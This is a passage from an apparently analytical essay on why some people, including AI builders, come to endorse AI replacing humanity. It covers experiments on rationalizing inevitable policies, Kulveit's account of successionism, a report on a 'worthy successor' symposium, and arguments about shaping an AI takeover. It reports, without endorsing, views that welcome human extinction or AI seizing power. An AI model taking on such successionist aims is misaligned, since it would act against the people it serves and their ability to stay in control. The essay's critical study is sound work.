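standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Studies this small miss many real effects, and when they do find one they tend to exaggerate its size.

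The second study was larger, with 258 American adults, and concerned a ban on using a cell phone while driving. Laurin and colleagues also wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that people might like a law better when it is sure to pass because it seems more sensible than one that faces opposition. Half the participants therefore read about a ban in the United States, and half about the same ban in India. Both groups had the same cues about how sensible the law was, but only the first group would be subject to it.

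Participants then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much they would mind being unable to. Among those who read about their own country, people facing a certain ban valued the freedom less than the control group did (p = .02), while people facing an uncertain ban valued it more than the control group did, whether the chance of defeat was quite small (p = .04) or reasonable (p = .001). The news about India had no reliable effect. Each group had only about 32 people, but the second study repeated the pattern of the first with a different restriction and measure, which makes it less likely that both results were flukes.

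These findings are hard to reconcile with the tuition study. Students who thought a tuition increase was 80 percent likely minded it less than students who thought it was 20 percent likely, even though an 80 percent chance meant the increase might still be avoided. One possibility is that the students saw nothing they could do, while the drivers read that officials still had to vote. Another is that both groups of students were resisting. Kay and colleagues did not include students who heard nothing about a tuition change, so their results do not show whether the 80 percent group felt better about an increase than they would have with no news. Resistance might fade gradually as an outcome becomes more certain, and turn into rationalization only when the outcome is nearly certain. The phone study slightly supports this idea, because the reaction was weaker when the ban was more likely, though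 the difference between the two uncertain groups was small enough that it could be due to chance.

If Laurin and colleagues are right that absoluteness matters, a forecaster who gives replacement a 95 percent chance could make an audience more opposed to it, while one who rounds that up to certainty could make the same audience more favorable.

People could also quickly stop approving of an outcome once it no longer seems inevitable. Laurin and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that this might help explain the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. Citizens may rationalize a regime as long as it seems permanent, then turn on it when they see similar regimes fall.

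### Before and after a change takes effect

The experiments so far concern outcomes people expected. Laurin later examined what happens at the moment an expected change becomes real, in three field studies reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018).

The first study was about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements. Those who answered on the Tuesday just after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday just before. Everyone who answered before the ban could already have known it was coming, and hardly anyone who answered after it began had had time to find out what living with it was like.

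The second study followed smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers estimated twice how much of their smoking took place in various locations. Those who gave their second estimate after the law took effect lowered their figures for the banned places, while those who gave it just before did not. Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the law would restrict them. Some may also have been reluctant to admit to smoking where it had just become illegal.

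Laurin preregistered her third study, meaning that she published her plan in advance. She surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The more real the presidency had come to feel to people, the more their attitudes improved. Laurin commented that it is not rational for a disappointing performance to raise someone's confidence in a leader.

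These results are harder to attribute to small samples of students reading about hypothetical laws, because the changes were real. They also suggest that expecting a change has only part of the effect of living with it. If the same holds for replacement, people would rationalize it most after it happened, when their approval could no longer affect the decision.

### A rival explanation

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, found a similar change in much larger samples and explained it differently. They analyzed survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seat belt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands (Technical University of Munich, *Why people reject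 new rules*, 2025). People objected more to each kind of measure before it took effect than afterwards.

Because participants only read about the measures, the experiments rule out the possibility that people had simply learned from experience that a policy, such as a smoking ban, was less trouble than they feared. Participants in Britain and Germany read about a measure such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat. Half read that it was about to begin and half that it had been in force for a year. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* describes two of the experiments, in which 244 people in Britain considered mandatory vaccination and 809 in Germany considered a motorway speed limit. In both, participants were less angry about the measure when it was described as already in place, whether or not they generally supported vaccination or speed limits. The difference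 was larger for the vaccine mandate.

Granulo and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in attention. Before a change, people focus on the change itself, and above all on what they will have to give up. Afterwards, they think less about those losses and notice the benefits to society, such as better public health. In the experiments, participants who thought a measure was already in force focused less on their own losses, which partly explained why they objected less. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, the abstract of a talk on the same research, adds that stressing the benefits to society reduced the early resistance, while stressing personal losses kept it going.

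This explanation does not require discomfort about being stuck. The two accounts also seem to differ on how people who stand to lose the most will react. If people are reducing dissonance, a bigger loss gives them more to rationalize, and the frequent drivers did rationalize more than the others. If they are shifting their attention, anything that keeps a loss in mind should keep them opposed, as Granulo and colleagues found. But reminding someone of a loss is different from making the loss bigger. A person might also reduce dissonance by not thinking about what she has lost, in which case shifting her attention would be how she rationalizes. Kay and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments revealed little about the mental steps involved.

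The results on timing are easier to reconcile. Laurin and colleagues found that people favored a restriction more when it was certain to take effect than when they had heard of no restriction. Granulo and colleagues found that people objected most to measures that were still on the way. Both could be right, because Laurin's team compared upcoming measures with none, while Granulo's compared them with existing ones.

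The two accounts differ on whether people's later judgment is the better one. The dissonance account implies that people fool themselves, whereas the attention account implies that they exaggerate the costs of a change when they face it and see it more fairly afterwards. A defender of replacement could use the attention account to argue that today's dread is only a reaction to the transition and that people would get over it.

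That argument works only if people have benefits to notice once the transition is over. For example, smokers who lose the right to smoke at work also breathe cleaner air there. The defender would first have to show that replacement offers people something comparable. The experiments also measured anger and resistance. Someone who is no longer angry about a speed limit has accepted it, but may still think the old limit was better.

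The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* notes that Granulo and colleagues did not account for how much people trust their government. People who distrust whoever imposes a change may resent it for much longer, and many people would have little reason to trust an AI system that had taken power over them.

### Outcomes too bad to rationalize

The outcomes in these experiments ranged from a ban on water bottles to a four-year presidency, all far less serious than the loss of human control over the world. Participants could expect to keep voting, voicing complaints and living much as before.

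People rationalize more when more is at stake, but probably only up to some point, after which the effect weakens or reverses. Laurin and colleagues caution that some restrictions may be "too sudden or abhorrent" to rationalize, even when they are absolute. They ask readers to imagine the American government announcing that the state would arrange all marriages from now on. Kay and colleagues likewise note that people sometimes rebel, although history contains more acquiescence than revolution. None of the experiments shows where that point is, or whether replacement is past it.

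Whether expecting replacement by AI makes people like it more may depend on how they picture it. A gradual handover to friendly machines is easier to like than human extinction, and both count as replacement. Timing could matter too. The tuition changes were at most three years off, while Sutton expected superintelligent agents to be several decades away. If people fully rationalize a change only once it feels real, most have probably not begun to rationalize this one.

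### Experiments on AI

Recent experiments have tested how people respond to messages about AI, including how soon it will arrive and how much good it will do. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that readers came to expect automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences and economic outlook hardly changed. They became neither more nor less favorable toward the technology. However, the experiment varied how soon AI would arrive, not how certain its arrival was, and people who read that something will arrive in 2030 may still doubt that it will arrive at all.

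For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most of them read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI, and the study varied how good a future the statement described. An optimistic statement reduced the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. A balanced statement, which called the future uncertain, raised it by 4.0.

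Among the people who read no statement, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Expecting job losses had evidently not made most of them content to let the losses happen. This does not refute the rationalization hypothesis, because people who want politicians to intervene presumably think that politicians can still change something, and Laurin and colleagues would predict that such people resist.

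Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett come closest to separating acceptance from endorsement. They studied the common argument that AI safety rules should be loosened because a rival country will otherwise get ahead. EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the program of a meeting of social psychologists, summarizes their results. In two studies with 762 people in total, warnings about a rival's progress made people feel more threatened but did not increase their explicit support for deregulation. In a further study with 595 people, similar warnings did make people more willing to consent to repealing existing rules, through milder attitudes such as tolerance and acceptance. A government could mistake this consent for enthusiasm. However, the warnings were about a threat and did not present AI as inevitable.

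Messages about AI can also affect attitudes to democracy. In experiments in the United States and Britain, people who read that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. The researchers argue that governments could counter this by stressing that the path of AI is not yet settled. If they are right, telling people that they have no choice about AI may reduce their trust in the institutions through which they could influence it.

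One older experiment did vary inevitability, but it concerned a flaw in AI. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave American managers a business case about using an algorithm to hire staff or approve loans. Some also read an essay arguing that nobody can fully rid such algorithms of bias. Those who read it became less willing to adopt the algorithm, by 0.28 standard deviations, and expected more lawsuits, rather than coming to tolerate the bias. But unlike students facing a tuition increase, the managers could easily avoid the algorithm's bias by leaving the decision to human reviewers.

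None of these experiments tested whether people rate an AI takeover as better when they are told it is certain rather than probable. A test could be modeled on the speed limit study. Three groups would read the same description of replacement. One would also read that it is certain, another that it is very likely but that governments could still prevent it, and the third would read nothing about its chances. If people rationalize replacement as they did speed limits, the first group should rate it higher than the third group does, and the second should rate it lower than the third does. The differences should be largest among those who expect to be alive when it happens. The researchers would also need to ask separately whether people think replacement would be good and whether they would put up with it, since a forecast might change only the second answer.

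## Whether dissonance explains endorsement among AI builders

The students and voters in these experiments heard about outcomes that other people would decide. People who build AI help produce the outcome themselves, and some of them think it could be terrible. Dissonance should affect them at least as strongly, since psychologists first studied it in people who had to live with their own choices.

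The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionism spreads partly because it relieves this discomfort. Memetics treats ideas, or memes, as competitors for space in people's minds, by analogy with genes. An idea can spread because it is true and useful, but also because it makes people feel better. Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true, though he says he thinks it false and dangerous.

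Kulveit's account begins with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two of a person's beliefs can also lead to conflicting predictions, and Kulveit takes this conflict to be dissonance. When many people feel the same conflict, they are receptive to an idea that resolves it. Such an idea can develop without anyone designing it, as people recombine older ideas and repeat the versions that ease the discomfort. One reader objected that wanting to be a hero is a desire, not a prediction. That seems right, but the rest of the account only requires the conflict to be unpleasant.

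### Five sources of tension

Kulveit lists five tensions and, separately, the stories that could relieve them. They pair up roughly as follows.

| Tension | Why it is uncomfortable | A story that relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Building what one thinks is dangerous | People want to see themselves as good, yet they are speeding up a technology that they fear | Heroic: the builders are bringing a greater form of life into the world |
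| Sadness at obsolescence | Better machines would undermine human agency and achievement | Desirable: the machines are our children and will carry on our work |
| Dread of catastrophe | A future without anything of value is painful to think about | Desirable: a world of AI successors would be full of value |
| Wanting to be on the winning side | Opposing what looks certain to win means expecting to lose | Inevitable: history is heading toward AI, and its supporters are on the right side |
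| Faith in progress | Technology has made people better off for centuries, which clashes with warnings about AI | Desirable: succession is the next step in progress |

Believing that replacement is inevitable relieves some of these tensions and makes others worse. An engineer who thinks AI will take over no matter what she does may feel less guilty, because quitting would change nothing. But if she dreads a takeover, thinking it is certain makes the dread worse, and she can escape it only by coming to see the takeover as less bad, or even good. So if Kulveit is right, people who are convinced that replacement is inevitable should be the most strongly drawn to endorsing it.

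Successionism is only one way for the engineer to resolve her dissonance. She could also resign. Kulveit points out that she could instead tell herself that it is better if the good guys build AI first, that she has to stay close to the work to make it safer, or that the risk is not so high. He considers successionism less common than these beliefs.

Because people can reduce dissonance in many ways, it can explain only part of why some AI builders endorse human replacement. Suppose a company has 100 uneasy engineers, and five of them become successionists. Dissonance might explain why all 100 adopted some comforting belief, but something else would have to explain why those five chose successionism.

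Kulveit makes one testable prediction, that the pressure will grow as powerful AI gets closer and will be strongest among people with close social ties to its developers. A survey that found more successionists inside AI companies than outside would not show that dissonance was the cause, because people who already like the idea of AI successors have more reason to work there. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they took the job, much as Laurin surveyed Americans before and after Trump's inauguration, and Kulveit offers no data of this kind.

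### A symposium in New York

Journalists have begun to report what successionists say to one another. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), attended on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy.

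Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans did not survive. He reasoned that AI systems had learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said cheerfully, "I'm okay with it." A biologist at the same table wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Other guests hoped to preserve some version of humanity through life extension or mind uploading, and not everyone used the word "successionist".

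The researcher's remark is close to what Kulveit would predict, because it comes from someone close to the work and describes a loss as a kind of survival. His reason is also weak. Libraries preserve human writing too, and hardly anyone would be content with human extinction because the libraries survived.

One remark at a party is not enough to show whether he needed the comfort. A cheerful person may have overcome his dread, never felt any, or reached his view by reasoning badly about what matters. Because he is anonymous, other researchers cannot ask him what he believed before he took the job.

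The report is also a poor guide to how many people endorse replacement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at the event, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, the guests were a very unrepresentative sample. Carson's presence also shows that not everyone who attended agreed with the majority there.

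Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, reports that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold the belief but that they have great influence. Both could be right, since a handful of senior people can direct a great deal of research. Learning what share of AI builders endorse replacement would require a survey of a random sample of them.

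### What explaining a belief can show

Even a complete explanation of why AI builders endorse replacement would not show that replacement would be bad. A man who cannot afford new brakes may believe for that reason that his old ones are fine. They could still be fine, and the way to find out is to check them.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related complaint in the comments under Kulveit's post. He thinks the spread of ideologies deserves much more study, but he considers it bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three posts. The first would explain, in terms both sides could accept, how ideologies spread, the second would rebut successionism, and only the third would explain its appeal.

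One of the counterarguments in Kulveit's short appendix bears on inevitability. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then slide to the claim that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. People who argue from inevitability are especially prone to this, because the supposedly inevitable successors are the ones competition will produce, whether or not anyone would have chosen them.

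Ngo also thought that someone could write a very similar post about people who fear AI. Another reader wondered whether being nearly certain of doom was comfortable for them personally, since more bad news hardly hurts if things are already hopeless, and no single person's failure decides the fate of the world. A third recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal of AI risk is the feeling of knowing an enormously important secret.

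Kulveit largely accepted the point. He replied that he had overlapping concerns about the "doom memeplex", the set of ideas associated with expecting catastrophe, and agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, such explanations are a poor way to tell true beliefs from false ones. A reader who finds successionism less convincing after reading his post might have reacted the same way to a post about a true belief.

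Some readers doubted that relief from tension does much to explain why people become successionists. One suspected Kulveit of assuming that successionists' minds work like his own, and thought most of them trust in progress so completely that they never feel the fear or sadness. Another thought most successionists reach their view largely by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-run future. This reader warned that if we explained beliefs in general by the comfort they bring, we would have no grounds for trusting any of them.

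Kulveit answered that he had never claimed most ideas spread by relieving dissonance. Some spread because they are useful, such as the rule that drivers stop at red lights. But successionism does not help anyone predict events or coordinate with others, so he thinks its spread needs another explanation. He doubts that careful reasoning accounts for much of it. Questions about value are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and he says almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses.

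This reply gives some reason to look for causes of endorsement other than the arguments, but it does not show that dissonance is the cause. People also adopt views because their friends hold them, because the views are exciting, or because they help to raise money. The difficulty of questions about value is just as much a reason to doubt people who confidently reject successionism as people who confidently endorse it. Dissonance probably pushes some AI builders toward endorsement, given how readily it influenced voters and drivers, but nobody yet knows how many builders it affects or how strongly.

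### Why the fox's approval counts for little

One part of Kulveit's case survives these objections. How people came to endorse an outcome can show that their endorsement is poor evidence that the outcome is good, even if it does not show that the outcome is bad. Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences helps explain why. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes his account, in which people unconsciously adapt their preferences in reaction to the pain of wanting what they cannot have.

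In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, the fox loses nothing by his own account, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them, so it is hard to justify keeping him away by citing his preferences. Similarly, if people welcome replacement because somebody told them it was certain, an AI company could not justify building the successors by citing their welcome.

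The preface to the 2016 edition discusses the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt to anything. Every policy would then satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. The Stoic view that people should welcome whatever is fated has the same weakness.

Some invented numbers show how much the evidence weakens. Suppose that independent judges endorse 80 percent of good outcomes and 20 percent of bad ones. If you begin with no idea whether an outcome is good, and one of these judges endorses it, the odds that it is good become

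$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4,$$

or four to one, which is a probability of 80 percent. Now suppose that half the judges endorse anything they think is unavoidable, and you cannot tell which half. If a judge picked at random endorses an unavoidable outcome, the odds are only

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5,$$

which is a probability of 60 percent. If all the judges were like this, the odds would be even, and you would have learned nothing. The endorsement would still not count *against* the outcome.

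Elster approves of what he calls character planning, in which a person knowingly shapes her desires to fit what she can have, as the Stoics tried to do. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly explains how this differs from the fox's change of desire. The difference cannot simply be that the fox's change is unconscious, because most preferences form unconsciously, including a hungry person's desire for food.

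Colburn proposes that the fox's preference is suspect because the influence on it is covert, which means it works only while hidden. His example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience wants ice cream afterwards and assumes this is because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learns about the advertisements must either find other reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire. Likewise, the fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realized he believed it only because they were out of reach.

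This helps explain why Kulveit recommends learning about the pressure to find a comforting story. He hopes that this knowledge can act as a "weak antibody", especially when the story makes the listener a hero. An AI builder who knows about the pressure has to ask, like the cinema audience, whether her other reasons for welcoming replacement are good enough.

Colburn's distinction also makes it harder to accuse Sutton of sour grapes. Sutton says openly that if AI is the inevitable next step, we should embrace it. The influence of inevitability on his view is therefore not covert, and on this point he resembles the Stoics more than the fox. His inference is still invalid, but he is not hiding it from himself. Covert influence is more likely in someone who never mentions inevitability and has recently come to believe that human beings never had much value.

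### The avoidability test

People can check their own endorsement by asking whether they would press the imaginary button that prevents replacement, assuming they would still get every cure and convenience that AI could have given them. The only difference would be that humans stayed in charge.

The condition that pressing the button has no drawbacks excludes other motives. Someone might oppose a real treaty because she fears how governments would enforce it or because she is waiting for a cure, and neither reason shows that she wants humans to lose power. She passes the test if she would leave the button alone. If she would press it, she either accepted replacement without endorsing it or endorsed it only because she thought it was coming.

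Elster tentatively suggested a similar criterion, that people's preferences are not autonomous if they reverse when the available options change. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, finds that this criterion conflicts with Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution. Once people could imagine a fairer industrial society, they thought less of the one they had and came to prefer life before industry. Elster counted this reversal as a gain in autonomy, so a reversal can also be a sign of learning. For example, a person might turn against replacement on finding that governments could stop it, because she would also learn that governments are better at cooperating than she had supposed.

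Mongin also questions whether people can judge situations they know to be impossible. Shoppers can easily rank goods they cannot afford, but ranking societies that nobody has lived in is much harder. Someone who has long taken replacement for granted may not know what she would want if humans could stay in charge.

A more serious problem is that a person who has rationalized thoroughly could pass the test. The fox would say that he wouldn't eat the grapes even if he could reach them, because they are sour. A stricter version of the question makes human control the default. It asks whether you would want humanity to hand power to AI systems if they could never take over otherwise. It also helps to ask when the person formed the opinion. Someone who favored AI successors before she thought they were inevitable, and before her salary depended on building them, is less likely to have talked herself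 into it.

Two readers who commented on Kulveit's post in effect applied the test to themselves. One, who does not work in AI, wants people to develop powerful AI "even if AI development is stoppable", because this reader expects humans to find a way to destroy themselves sooner or later and thinks AI would at least survive. That reason for building powerful AI does not depend on inevitability. The other would perhaps pause all development "in an ideal world", but believes it is too late and wants to get the best terms possible. This reader has accepted that AI will be more capable than people but still hopes that humanity survives, so there is no endorsement of human replacement to test.

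Sutton's answer is less clear. In the interview that Landymore describes, Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK" for something else to surpass them. This claim about value does not depend on a forecast, but it is conditional. Someone who thinks that humans are not holding the universe back could agree with it and still want to stop replacement.

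He also brought up his own button, asking whether parents would want one that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be horrified by it. But that button would end a life that had already begun, whereas the avoidability test is about whether to hand over power at all. That choice is closer to deciding whether to have a child, which even a couple who would never harm one can decide against.

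Faggella passes more clearly. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a worthy successor, which includes having more moral value than all of humanity. Vox reports that he asked the symposium audience whether we should let AI spread consciousness if it could do so much further than humans can, a question that makes sense only if we could also refuse.

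The philosopher Derek Shiller passes even the strict version of the test. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should choose to die out once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. He begins with the widely held view that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small gain for ourselves, even if our actions affect which people are born. He sees no good reason to treat benefits differently, so he concludes that we should also greatly improve future lives when doing so requires only a small sacrifice. Human lives are far from the best possible, since people age, treat each other cruelly and want things they can never have. Land, energy and materials would therefore do more good supporting artificial beings without these troubles.

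In Shiller's proposal, humans would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He rules out forcing replacement on people who object, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He says replacement would be the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether we are obliged to do it. His conclusion is advice about a choice, so it would be pointless if replacement were going to happen anyway.

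The charge of making a virtue of necessity does not fit a view like this, though the view may still be wrong. Shiller assumes, without trying to prove it, that engineers will be able to build whatever kind of conscious minds they like and can fairly easily leave out human vices. He also has to persuade people that a better life for someone else is a good enough reason for their own species to end. Critics have to answer him on those points, and speculating about his motives would not help.

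## What can still be shaped when the outcome is fixed

If AI systems were certain to take over, Shiller's advice to make way for them would become pointless, because humanity would have no choice. But people could still work for Shiller's other aims, that the successors live much better lives than ours and that nobody is forced aside. The forecast that AI systems will replace humanity leaves open which systems will do it, what they will value, whether people will agree to the change, and whether any humans will survive it.

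The forecast fixes a type of event but not which instance of it will occur. "A monarch dies and somebody else takes the throne" is a type, and each actual succession is an instance. Henry I of England knew that he would die, so he made his barons swear to accept his daughter Matilda, but when he died in 1135 his nephew Stephen seized the crown and a long civil war followed. Elizabeth I's death was just as certain, but her minister Robert Cecil had secretly prepared the way for James VI of Scotland, and James took over peacefully in 1603. Preparation sometimes fails, as Henry's did, but the certainty of a monarch's death does not make it pointless.

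The logic is the same for AI. Let $g$ be "AI systems replace humanity and it goes well" and $b$ be "AI systems replace humanity and it goes badly". As before, $\square$ means that something is true in every future still open. Anyone who accepts the inevitability premise accepts $\square(g \lor b)$, but

$$\square(g \lor b) \not\Rightarrow (\square g \lor \square b).$$

A tossed coin is sure to land heads or tails, but before the toss neither result is sure.

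The forecast could come true in very different ways. In one future, people vote over several decades to give more and more decisions to AI systems that care about them, and their grandchildren live well. In another, a single company's AI system seizes power in a week and everyone dies.

### What Sutton leaves open

In the interview with Patel, Sutton granted that succession could turn out well or badly and added, "We should try to make it good." He therefore seems to think that the form succession takes is less fixed than succession itself.

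Sutton wants people to be modest about shaping the future. He told Patel that they should not feel entitled to a good future merely because they were here first, and he asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have. When Patel compared shaping AI to giving children sound values, Sutton agreed that teaching general principles could make some futures more likely. He also expected the children to develop values that seem strange to their parents.

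Sutton's wish that change be voluntary makes more sense once we separate the type from the instance. People who cannot refuse replacement may still be able to accept or reject particular terms. A tenant whose building the city will tear down has no say over the demolition, but she can still bargain over compensation, choose her next apartment and pick a moving date. In a handover, people could likewise vote on how it proceeds, or those who want no part of it could keep some land and their own laws. The biologist at Faggella's symposium expected only a select group of people to merge with AI, which would be a much less voluntary instance.

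Agreeing to the terms of an event is still weaker than agreeing to the event itself. If the tenant signs for the larger of two payments, the city cannot say that she wanted her home demolished.

### Marx and the midwife

Karl Marx also thought people could improve a transition that they could not prevent. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), he wrote that a society that has discovered the laws of its own development cannot skip the phases of that development or abolish them by legislation, but it can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". This was one reason he gave so much space to English factory legislation, from which he thought other countries could learn. Those laws did not end capitalism, but they protected some of the people living under it. An act of 1833, for example, barred most textile mills from employing children under nine.

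Drago finds Marx inconsistent for holding that the workers' revolution was a law of history and yet writing a famous pamphlet to help start it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, asked why anyone should work for something inevitable. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes his view that the revolution is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", not in spite of it. On this view, the pamphlet could be one of the revolution's causes, much as Chrysippus thought that calling the doctor could be fated along with the recovery.

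Cohen thought socialism would come through people's choices. A critic writing for the socialist website Left Voice calls his position fatalist because he thought socialism would be humanity's only rational choice, but a fatalist believes the outcome will come whatever people choose.

Cohen's reply explains why workers as a group have to act, but a single worker could still leave the revolution to the others. Marx's remark about birth-pangs gives her a reason to join, because she may affect how long the revolution takes and how many people it kills, even if she makes no difference to whether it comes. An engineer or a diplomat who thinks replacement is certain has the same sort of reason to care how it happens.

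Cohen himself pointed out a flaw in the metaphor in lectures he published in 2000. A midwife delivers a baby without having to design it, so Marxists who thought of themselves as midwives gave too little thought to how a socialist economy would work. Copying them would be an even worse mistake with AI, because engineers do design AI systems. If Sutton is right that the designers will understand the minds they build, people will have more control over their successors' character than any parent has had over a child's.

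Drago also notes that the global revolution never came. The factory acts were worth having because they helped children in the mills whether or not capitalism was about to end. People who want to steer succession could look for measures that would also help if succession never happened. For instance, an AI system that reliably tells the truth would make a better successor and be more useful to humans who stayed in charge.

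### Choosing which technology comes first

Drago proposes steering by changing the order in which technologies arrive. He coined "technocalvinism" for the belief that nobody can change technology's course and that people are therefore blameless for speeding it up. The name refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved or damned.

Drago accepts that some inventions depend on earlier ones, since nobody could have built the internet before the Industrial Revolution. But at any given stage, he argues, people can choose what to work on next. They can develop defenses against cyberattacks without waiting for better attacks: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Deliberately developing protective or less harmful technologies sooner is called differential technological development.

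Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it while it was still much more expensive than coal, and it now competes on price. The US government also paid for the moon landings when no ordinary market would have, and so became an early customer for the makers of integrated circuits. Drago also counts the AI boom, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return.

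Early support can change which technology wins because many products get cheaper as companies make more of them. Suppose a new technology costs 100 per unit, its established rival costs 40, and the new technology's cost falls by 20 percent each time total production doubles. After five doublings it costs

$$100 \times 0.8^5 \approx 33,$$

which is less than the rival. Without early buyers it would have stayed at 100, and everyone might have concluded that it could never compete.

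Drago hopes for something similar from AI that helps people do their jobs instead of doing the jobs for them. He expects such tools to improve quickly because they have many individual customers, who give faster feedback than large companies do. He also wants AI models that each work for one person and learn what that person knows, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and powerful systems confined to narrow fields such as predicting the shapes of proteins. His company is building the personal models, so he has a commercial interest in this future, as the founders of Mechanize do in theirs.

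He thinks a few people could make a large difference, because few researchers can advance the most capable systems. He says Meta reportedly offered one of them a billion dollars and had to raise the offer by half a billion after the researcher refused. He also thinks the opportunity may pass, because people who lose their jobs to machines have less to spend on tools that would have kept them employed. The market for those tools could then shrink just when people need them most.

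Barnett and colleagues give the determinist answer that competition will undo these choices. The falling cost of tools does not fully rebut this argument, because autonomous machines also get cheaper as more are made. A cleaner with an excellent vacuum still has to earn a living, so cleaning a room cannot cost less than her wage for the time it takes, a limit that does not apply to a robot. AI agents have also improved a good deal since late 2025, when Drago could point out that tools were the more useful product.

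Drago admits that tools may not stay competitive at every task and that he cannot guarantee success. He adds that Mechanize cannot either, which is true but does not make the two plans equally likely to work. His examples show that people can bring a technology forward, but not that it can survive indefinitely against a cheaper alternative that does the same job.

Even so, the determinist answer applies only to choices that put someone at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human cleaners may lose to one that uses robots, but we can infer little from that about who will own the robots or what laws will govern them. The technology writer Kelly (2010), who also thinks inventions arrive in much the same order each time, cites the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have thought of independently. Once railroads and electric motors existed, somebody was probably going to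 combine them, but people still decided where each line ran and how much a ticket cost.

If Drago succeeded, and AI extended human abilities so well that people remained dominant, Sutton could still call the result succession by augmented humans.

### Approving only some successors

Faggella's "worthy successor" proposal is a conditional endorsement that welcomes some instances of replacement and rejects others. According to a June 2025 press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he wants advanced AI to become so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. In New York, according to Vox, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to only the torch that now carries it.

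In the torch image, the new torch is lit only if the successor can feel, and inevitability cannot guarantee that. A system could outcompete every human and feel nothing. Faggella knows that some successions would be bad. *AI After Us*, his podcast conversation with Wright (2026), covered both the traits of a worthy successor and the "succession scenarios to avoid".

A person who would welcome a worthy successor has no reason yet to welcome whichever one is coming. Similarly, someone who would gladly sell her house for a million dollars has not agreed to sell it for ten thousand, even if the bank is about to force a sale. If replacement is certain and most of the likely successors are unworthy, anyone who accepts Faggella's standard has reason to be alarmed.

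The standard is also hard to apply, because the "you" who would gladly prefer the successor could be anyone, and people disagree about what to look for. Shiller looks for better lives, while Patel would want honesty and a refusal to do harm. Faggella introduced *Joscha Bach*, his interview with the cognitive scientist, as the sixth and last in a series on which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". The series had reached episode 30 by 2026, evidently because the question needed more discussion than he had expected.

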